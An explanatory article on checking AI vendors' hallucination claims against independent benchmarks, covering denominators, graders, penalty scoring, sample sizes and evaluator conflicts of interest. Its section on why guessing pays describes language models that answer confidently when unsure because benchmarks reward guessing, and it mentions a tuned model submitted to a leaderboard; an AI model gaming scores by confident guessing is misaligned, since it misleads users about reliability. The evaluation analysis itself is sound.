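# Checking AI Vendors' Factuality Claims Against Independent Measurement

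## What a claim about factuality contains

A factuality claim is a statement about how often an AI model gives false information. Companies that sell AI publish such claims when they release a model, usually as a percentage improvement on the previous model, and outside testers publish their own figures. These models are language models, computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. A developer (a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) then trains the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model can produce a fluent, confident sentence whether or not it learned the relevant fact in training. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

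On April 23, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, the company's test of factual knowledge, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Twelve days later, OpenAI announced in *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) that a different model with almost the same name, GPT-5.5 Instant, would be the new default in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this model had made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance.

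Both can be true because they concern different models, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5, and come from different tests. Artificial Analysis asked short expert questions and allowed no documents or web search, while OpenAI used difficult medical, legal and financial requests and a grading model that could search the web. The 52.5% is also a change between two models, so it doesn't show how often either one errs.

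The 86% is a level, but with an unusual denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other model on the leaderboard at the time. The 86% applies to the remaining 43%, so about 37% of all its responses were wrong. Reading the 86% as a share of all responses would more than double the error rate.

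### Where the figures come from

Developers report most of their own tests in a system card, a document released with a model that also covers matters such as misuse and security. Outside testers tend to publish leaderboards, which rank many models on the same benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them). Leaderboards depend on automated evaluations, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the scorer. An audit is usually smaller and tests a product, such as a news assistant or a legal research tool, in the form its customers use. Outside examiners ask it questions and check the answers. In a stricter sense, an audit means verifying a developer's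 claims with access to its unpublished records.

Tests also differ in what the model may consult. In a closed-book test, such as AA-Omniscience, it answers from memory alone. A grounded test supplies documents and checks whether the answer stays within them. Artificial Analysis grades legal work this way in its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, where one material hallucination sets the score for the whole task to zero. Because a grounded test compares answers with the documents rather than with the facts, a summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in the source passes, and a true remark that the source does not support can fail.

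With web search, the model must find its own documents, so the result depends on the search engine and how well the model reads what it finds, as well as on its memory. OpenAI measured its GPT-5 models on ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled and found that 4.5% of the claims by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. Readers can't infer from these figures how either model would do without search.

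### The eight parts of a claim

Any factuality claim has eight parts: the model and its setting, the comparison model, the prompts, the tools, the rule for what counts as an error, the grader, the denominator and the uncertainty. A figure that lacks any of these can be read in more than one way.

A product name rarely identifies the model. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort (the amount of intermediate work a model does before it answers), and the 86% comes from the highest, "xhigh". Different versions can also share a name. OpenAI's 52.5% describes the version of GPT-5.5 Instant it announced on May 5, while Artificial Analysis, in *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)*, lists a version under the same name with a release date of June 25.

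A relative figure has to be read against its baseline. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, so the 52.5% reduction doesn't show how the model compares with rival products. It also doesn't show how often the model is wrong. Inaccurate claims could have fallen from 20% of all claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%, and a hospital would treat those results very differently. The baseline can also change, since OpenAI notes in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that its values for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the values at launch.

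The size of a factuality gain depends on the prompts used to measure it. In OpenAI's announcement, the new model made 52.5% fewer inaccurate claims on high-stakes prompts, but 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI states in the system card that these prompt sets do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says evaluators should disclose the context of use, because some tests represent a typical user and others a specialist or a malicious user.

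A factuality claim also depends on which tools the tested model could use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at deciding when to use web search. Such a model may answer some questions from memory and others from retrieved pages, and a closed-book score covers only the answers from memory. Giving the grader web access helps catch errors but does not help the tested model avoid them.

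The definition of an error is partly a convention. Jackson and colleagues illustrate theirs with a question about the heat content of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. They grade "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as an abstention, and they count only "28.0" as a hallucination. A stricter tester could count "25" as an error too, which would make every model that rounds its numbers look worse. Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. Some define it as a contradiction of the model's input or training data, whereas Jackson and colleagues check answers against authoritative sources.

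A person, or more often another model, then has to apply the convention. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because its verdicts agreed with human grading better than those of three other models they tried. Artificial Analysis now uses GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to grade a leaderboard on which OpenAI competes. Short answers and a fixed answer key leave little room for the grader to favor OpenAI's models. Grading long conversational replies is harder because the grader must find the factual claims before it can check them, and every error it overlooks lowers the reported error rate.

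The denominator, such as the number of claims or the number of responses, is the part most likely to mislead a careful reader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on conversations flagged by users, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

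A little arithmetic shows how this happens. If each claim is false with probability *q*, independently of the others, a response with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A response with ten claims and a 5% error rate per claim has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate falls to 4% but the response grows to thirteen claims, the chance is 41%. A model can therefore make fewer errors per claim without giving more error-free responses. These figures assume independent errors, whereas real errors cluster, so they are only a guide, but adding claims still raises the chance of an error.

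The effect can run the other way. In OpenAI's browsing test, the share of claims that were incorrect fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a reduction of 65%. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, a reduction of 78%. A marketing department could accurately cite either reduction.

The last part of a claim is its uncertainty, which headlines nearly always omit. GPT-5.5's 86% is based on about 2,580 questions, 43% of the 6,000 then in the test. If those questions were a random sample of the hard questions one might ask, the usual formula for a proportion would give a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same rate on 100 questions would have a margin of nearly 7 points.

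Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers to the same questions vary. The research group Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on a benchmark and obtained a mean score of 0.55, plus or minus 0.03. Another source had a different score. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not trace it exactly, because testers often do not report the prompt or the temperature (the degree of randomness in a model's choice of words).

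### Degrees of independence

None of the eight parts settles whether to trust the people who produced the number. How independent a test is depends on who wrote the questions, who ran it, who paid for it, and who saw the questions beforehand.

In a developer's internal evaluation, the answer to all four questions is normally the developer. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticized this practice in a keynote, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (reported by Stanford HAI in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). One advantage of internal evaluation is that the developer can use data an outside tester would struggle to match, such as OpenAI's store of conversations in which ChatGPT users complained of factual errors.

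Having outsiders write the questions does not guarantee much by itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark to which outside mathematicians contributed, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributors had not been told, and the facts came out only on the day OpenAI announced the performance of its o3 model. Having an outsider run the test is also not enough if the developer chooses what to submit. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the LM Arena leaderboard that differed substantially from the one it released to the public.

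Artificial Analysis is considerably more independent of the developers, though not entirely so. It writes its own AA-Omniscience questions with an automated agent and runs the test itself. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space, in *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that nobody pays to appear on the public site. The company earns its money from business subscriptions and private benchmarking, and some of its private benchmarking customers build AI. It also accepts early access from developers, as it did from OpenAI for GPT-5.5. This could lead to the Meta problem, since the model it tests through a private connection may differ from the one the public gets. The founders say they address this by opening accounts under other names and rerunning tests where the developer cannot recognize them. That is a sensible check on substitution, but it doesn't remove the commercial tie, which readers can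 only take into account.

Such ties are common among evaluators. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a firm that sells a developer both training data and evaluations has an incentive to design tests that suit the developer's models. The paper proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal.

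An evaluator may also benefit if the companies it tests do badly. Iterate.ai, an enterprise AI vendor, paid for *IBIB* (2026) and employs all its authors. The study ranks eleven systems from other companies, several of which compete with Iterate.ai. It discloses all this and reports no results for Iterate.ai's own system. The disclosure helps readers treat the rankings with caution, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

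Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training a model on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for mistakes or slant. The blind datasets in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology testing program, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, have the first advantage. *IBIB* concedes the drawback, calling a private question set "unfalsifiable by the reader". Artificial Analysis compromised by publishing 600 of the questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience and removing them from the current version, 1.1.

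## How scoring rules change the result

Two testers can grade every answer the same way and still rank models differently, because a ranking also depends on how the tester combines the grades. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had a different leader on each of its three main scores. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score.

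### Four scores from one set of grades

The AA-Omniscience grader sorts responses into four categories. Let C be the number of correct responses, P the partially correct ones, W the wrong ones, A the abstentions and N the total. Then:

- accuracy = C / N
- wrong-answer share = W / N
- Omniscience hallucination rate = W / (P + W + A)
- net score = 100 × (C − W) / N

Fable 5.1, run at "Max" reasoning effort with fallback to another model allowed, had an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%. The other 31.6% of its responses were not fully correct, and 70.0% of those, or 22.1% of all its responses, were wrong. Argon, run at "High" effort, had an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3%, so 4.3% of the remaining 51.7%, or 2.2% of all its responses, were wrong.

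| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| Wrong-answer share | 22.1% | 2.2% |
| Partially correct or abstained | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 |

Fable's hallucination rate is 16 times Argon's, and its wrong-answer share is ten times Argon's. A user who has just received an answer may care more about a fifth number, the chance that this answer is wrong. Excluding partial answers, this is W / (C + W), which is 24% for Fable and 4.4% for Argon.

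The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the two models look equal even though Fable gave about 20 more of each than Argon per 100 questions. Whether the extra correct answers outweigh the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason hallucinations persist. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

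They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, which seems easier. Any language model can serve as a judge by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above some cutoff. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus some correction terms that are usually small.

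A model has little basis for judging facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has just finished pretraining will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

The result does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

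If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

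Search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still improves a model's expected score when the search doesn't provide a clear answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

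The proof is simple and hard to dispute, but it applies to a test-taker that maximizes its score. The claim about the industry is less certain because it assumes that developers train and select models to do well on these benchmarks. That is plausible given how prominently they advertise the scores, but developers have other goals too. Argon abstained or gave a partial answer on about half the questions, so a developer can evidently produce a cautious model while most benchmarks still reward guessing.

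### Setting a price for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a model with confidence *p* expects

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make it pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *k* / (1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

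*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. The 2025 paper lists 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its formula. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

Applying three of these penalties to the same answers reverses the ranking of Fable and Argon. Each score below is accuracy minus the penalty times the share of wrong answers, calculated from unrounded figures.

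| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% confidence | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 50% confidence | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| 9 | 90% confidence | −130.7 | 28.3 |

The lead changes at a penalty of about 1.01, so the two models nearly tie under the net score's penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of their index could deduct half a point instead. Fable would then lead by about ten points, 57.3 to 47.2.

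With a penalty of nine points per error, Fable scores far below zero, which is what a model would get by refusing every question. Fable might do better if the test announced the penalty. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A model could reasonably treat this as a mild preference and answer whenever it was at least 50% sure. The same model might answer far fewer questions if the prompt specified a nine-point penalty.

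### Objections to penalty scoring

No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model is told what it is. If the penalty is hidden, every model has to strike some balance between answering and abstaining, and no imperfect model can be best for all penalties. A single model could lead at every threshold if the penalty were stated and the model adapted to it. They call this ability to adapt behavioral calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

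Penalties for wrong answers can also overrate refusal. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36, ahead of many useful systems. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The problem is now smaller among the leading models, which score around 50. A smaller penalty would raise the scores of models that answer often, but a model that always refuses would still score zero.

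A harder problem is that people express uncertainty by degrees, while the score has only a few categories. The AA-Omniscience grading instructions include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, to which the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The sample response disclaims knowledge but names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities, and under the instructions the grader marks it as not attempted. It gets the same zero as "I don't know", although a reader could check two names in a minute. Kalai and colleagues call their own division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as better than a scheme that doesn't allow for abstaining. They also note that it treats small and large errors alike.

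Later experiments raised a more practical doubt about whether models can follow a stated threshold. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran four frontier models under different abstention instructions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes accompanying their code, gives the number of questions as 4,326. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not by enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

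Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At a threshold of 75%, these models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, though, the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased the rate.

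This could happen because a model doesn't know how likely it is to be right. To rule that out, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Small open models are a poor guide to the best commercial ones, which at least responded to the threshold in the *Nature* experiment, but wording can affect larger models too. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), testers asked GPT-5.2 Thinking about charts after removing the images. It attempted an answer 54% of the time when the format instructions were lenient, and 88.8% of the time when they were strict, such as requiring only an integer. A tester who sees a high abstention rate should therefore vary the threshold before crediting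 the model with good judgement.

Software outside the model can also apply the threshold. It collects a confidence estimate for each answer, adjusts the estimate using questions with known answers, and releases only the answers above the threshold. Moon found that this worked better than the "I abstain" instruction at a 50% threshold when the adjustment used the test questions themselves. At a 75% threshold, it did worse than the instruction when the adjustment used a different question set from the test. A vendor that tunes such a filter on its own data can't assume that it will work on a customer's data.

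When comparing products, there is also a case for leaving the penalty out of the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages in a document collection before answering. The study deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile at 80% confidence or more. It gives products only the questions and a standard retrieval prompt, and applies the penalty afterwards. Customers rarely state a confidence threshold when they type a question, so this method measures a product's default caution. A low score may reflect a different balance between answering and abstaining, as well as poor knowledge. A buyer for whom errors are much more or less harmful than a four-point penalty implies should recalculate the score with a different penalty, using only the accuracy and the wrong-answer share.

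### From claims to responses

These scores suit questions with one short answer, but a long reply may contain many claims. Kalai and colleagues extend their framework to long replies by counting any reply with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives both the share of claims with any factual error and the share of responses with at least one *major* factual error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with web access, these were 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, as Marina Lyubimova reported from the card's charts for the website Aigazine.

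If errors are independent, the chance that a response with *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the error rate per claim. With *q* at 0.008, this gives 5.8% when *n* is about 7.4. A similar minimum holds without assuming independence. If 5.8% of responses contain errors, a hundred responses contain at least 5.8 errors. At 0.8 errors per hundred claims, that requires at least 725 claims, or about seven per response. The true average is probably higher, since some responses have several errors and the 5.8% leaves out minor ones.

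The formula badly mispredicts the response-level error rate in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 test. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, which makes it possible to estimate the total number of claims and compare the predicted rate with the reported one.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Predicted responses with any error | Reported responses with a major error |
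|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The predictions are three to six times too high. Much of the gap may come from the word "major", since a response whose only mistake is a slightly wrong date counts in the prediction but perhaps not in the report. Clustering also reduces the number of responses that contain an error. If 100 responses of ten claims each contain 50 false claims in total, about 40 responses will have at least one when the errors are independent, but only five will when the errors are concentrated in responses where all ten claims are false. Real errors tend to cluster because one misread web page or false assumption can make every claim based on it wrong, and because some topics are harder than others. Variation in length lowers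 the number further, as a few long responses can contain a large share of the claims. The published rates don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

The relationship can also change for a single model. In the GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5 Thinking had 1.1% incorrect claims and 7.3% of responses with a major error. Its claim-level rate was a quarter of that in the earlier chart, but its response-level rate was higher, most likely because the test had changed rather than the model. A buyer who needs to know how many responses contain an error should ask for that figure rather than try to derive it from the claim-level rate.

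### Relative and absolute reductions

The launch of GPT-5.2 also shows how much a percentage reduction depends on which two error rates are compared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) announced that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. An appendix to the same post shows that, with search, the share of responses without errors rose from 91.2% to 93.9%, so the share with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, or 27 fewer per thousand. Without search, the share with errors fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, or seven fewer per thousand.

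The system card, dated the same day, has slightly different figures. Mashable's report, reposted as *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), gives the card's rates as 5.8% with web access and 10.9% without.

| Comparison of GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking | Before | After | Absolute fall (points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, with web (system card) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.7 | 47% |
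| Responses with a major error, with web (system card) | 8.8% | 5.8% | 3.0 | 34% |
| Responses with errors, with search (launch post) | 8.8% | 6.1% | 2.7 | 31% |
| Responses with a major error, without web (system card) | 12.7% | 10.9% | 1.8 | 14% |
| Responses with errors, without search (launch post) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 0.7 | 6% |

A press release could truthfully use any figure from 6% to 47%. On launch day, Slashdot's *GPT-5.2 Arrives as OpenAI Scrambles To Respond To Gemini 3's Gains* reported another figure, a 38% reduction claimed by OpenAI. OpenAI's system card described the new model as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors, which fairly describes a gain of two or three responses in a hundred.

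Absolute and relative reductions are both valid. A hospital or law firm can use the absolute reduction to work out how many errors it would avoid in a given volume of work. The relative reduction is more useful for judging progress on errors that are already rare.

### How many responses a comparison needs

Small absolute differences are also hard to detect. Suppose one model makes an error in 4% of responses and its successor in 3%, a relative reduction of 25%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), with the usual 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The standard formula for two independent samples gives the number of responses needed from each model:

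*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300.

The first bracket depends on the chosen error risk and power, the second measures the random variation in the two rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. Halving the difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of responses needed. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, also a 25% reduction, takes only about 350 responses per model. Detecting GPT-5.2's improvement with search would take about 1,500 responses per model, and detecting its improvement without search, from 12.7% to 12.0%, would take about 35,000.

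Testers can often use fewer prompts by pairing them, which means giving both models the same ones. Some prompts are hard for any model, and with separate samples one model may get more of them by chance. With shared prompts, the cases where both models fail or both succeed cancel out, leaving only those where exactly one fails. If, in the example above, both models fail on 2% of prompts, only the older one fails on another 2%, and only the newer one fails on 1%, then the variation comes from just 3% of the prompts, and about 2,350 prompts are enough. The reduction depends on how much the models' failures overlap, and if the failures were unrelated, the tester would still need about 5,300.

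Jackson and colleagues found little variation when they ran a sample of models on AA-Omniscience ten times, but repeated runs don't show how scores would change with a different set of comparable questions. If Fable's and Argon's results were unrelated, the difference between their net scores would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, even with the 6,000 questions in the original test. Because both models answer the same questions, comparing their answers question by question would probably narrow that margin, but it is very unlikely to shrink it to the 0.2 points that separate them.

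Counting claims instead of responses doesn't solve the problem either. A developer that checks 5,300 responses with seven claims each has graded about 37,000 claims. If errors cluster, those claims provide much less information than 37,000 independent ones would, so a margin of error that assumes independence will be too narrow.

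## How developers measure their own models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 9.6% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a launch-day news story, misread the 9.6% as a share of responses and said that roughly one in ten could contain hallucinations. The gap between the two measures was small for GPT-5, since OpenAI found a major error in 11.6% of its responses. It was larger for o3, where 12.7% of claims were incorrect but 22.0% of responses contained a major error.

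### From a prompt to an error rate

OpenAI took the prompts for that test from ChatGPT traffic, and its later tests follow the same outline. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes three sets of prompts. The primary set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second contains conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The models answer the prompts, and a grading model with web access checks the answers for factual errors. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one error.

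An example in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the launch post for an earlier model, shows why the grader needs web access. Asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant described Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers. A grader without web access could easily have accepted Soto's contract as the correct answer.

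Counting errors is harder when a model corrects itself. In the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement, a user shows two models a flawed solution to √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks right. Both models first approve the solution, then find that its answer, x = 3, doesn't work. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the faulty step and solves the equation. OpenAI reasonably calls the second response stronger. But both responses contain a false statement, so a response-level error rate that covered mathematics would count them equally as errors.

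A developer can check its grader by having people judge a sample of the same claims. The share of verdicts on which they agree is not enough, though. If 90% of the claims are true, a grader that accepts everything will agree with careful human checkers 90% of the time without finding a single error. A useful check reports two numbers: the share of false claims the grader catches (*s*) and the share of true claims it wrongly rejects (*f*). If the true error rate is *q*, the grader will report

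*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 4% to 2%, and the grader catches 80% of false claims but also rejects 2% of true ones. The measured error rate will fall from 5.1% to 3.6%, a reduction of 30% instead of 50%. These false alarms make the improvement look smaller. Grading can also exaggerate progress if the new model's errors are subtler and the grader misses more of them. OpenAI's description of its hallucination tests for GPT-5.5 Instant doesn't give the grader's catch rate, its false alarm rate, or the number of prompts.

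### What OpenAI has reported since GPT-5

OpenAI has published a factuality result with most of its releases since GPT-5, but the comparison model, the prompts and the unit keep changing. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, whose figures appear in the previous section.

| Release | Compared with | Reported result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.9% to 9.6% incorrect | Claims |
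| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | o3 | 12.7% to 4.5% incorrect | Claims |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | "Prior models" | High-stakes: 26.8% fewer with web, 19.7% without. Flagged: 22.5% fewer with web, 9.6% without | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 33% fewer false claims, 18% fewer responses with errors | Both |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Flagged: claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer responses with errors | Both |
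| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes: 52.5% fewer. Flagged: 37.3% fewer | Claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Flagged: "slightly fewer" errors | Responses |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% lower on all three prompt sets | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes: over 60% lower. Other two sets: about 30% lower | Not stated |
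| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged: "substantially fewer" errors | Responses |

Unusually, the GPT-5.3 Instant post gives separate results with and without web access. On flagged conversations, the percentage reduction in errors was more than twice as large with the web as without it. That fits OpenAI's explanation that the model had become better at combining what it finds online with what it already knows. But the post gives no error rates, so the comparison can mislead. If the older model had error rates of 10% without the web and 4% with it, the reductions would be 0.96 and 0.90 percentage points, which are nearly the same.

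For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gave one figure per prompt set and did not say in the announcement whether the tested model could search. The announcement also has no figure for the factuality-heavy conversations, which OpenAI calls the primary set in the system card. That result appears only in a chart in the card, where OpenAI writes only that the model improved on all three sets, most of all on high-stakes prompts. OpenAI therefore led the announcement with the largest gain, on a set it had chosen for its difficulty.

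Longer answers may explain why GPT-5.4 improved less per response than per claim. According to *GPT-5.4's Real Improvement*, an article on aiproductivity.ai, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations, but it gives the average length of answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. GPT-5.4 averaged 3,311 characters and GPT-5.2 averaged 2,676, so GPT-5.4's answers were 24% longer. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, and errors were rare enough that few responses contained more than one, the share of responses with an error would be multiplied by about 0.67 × 1.24 = 0.83, a reduction of 17%. The match with 18% is suggestive but may be a coincidence. When OpenAI published new HealthBench results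 in July, GPT-5.4's answers averaged only 2,275 characters, fewer than GPT-5.2's.

OpenAI changed its wording for the next model, reporting that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% *more likely to be correct* than GPT-5.4's. This is different from being 23% less likely to be false. Taken literally, it means that if 60% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, 73.8% of GPT-5.5's would be, a 34% drop in errors. If GPT-5.4 started at 80%, GPT-5.5 would reach 98.4%, a 92% drop in errors. At most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts could have been correct under this reading, since a higher share multiplied by 1.23 would exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant that errors fell by 23%. Stating both models' rates would have made the meaning clear.

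OpenAI published two very different error comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol within a month. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. In August, *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate card for updated versions of the models, reported error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Both cards call the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but the August version ran in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while the July version stayed in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The cards also used different comparison models. GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model, while GPT-5.5 Instant answers with little reasoning, so it probably left more room for improvement. A company that read about the 60% reduction and then used Sol through Codex would have been using a version that OpenAI had not tested for that claim.

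The August card also doesn't specify whether the 60% refers to claims or responses, although OpenAI measured both. It describes Sol's improvements as statistically significant. The May card calls GPT-5.5 Instant's factuality gains "significant" but doesn't make clear whether this means statistically significant. It names no test for them, although OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test for disallowed content in the same document. That test uses only the prompts on which one model succeeds and the other fails, and checks whether the split is more lopsided than chance would produce. OpenAI could use the same test for factual errors.

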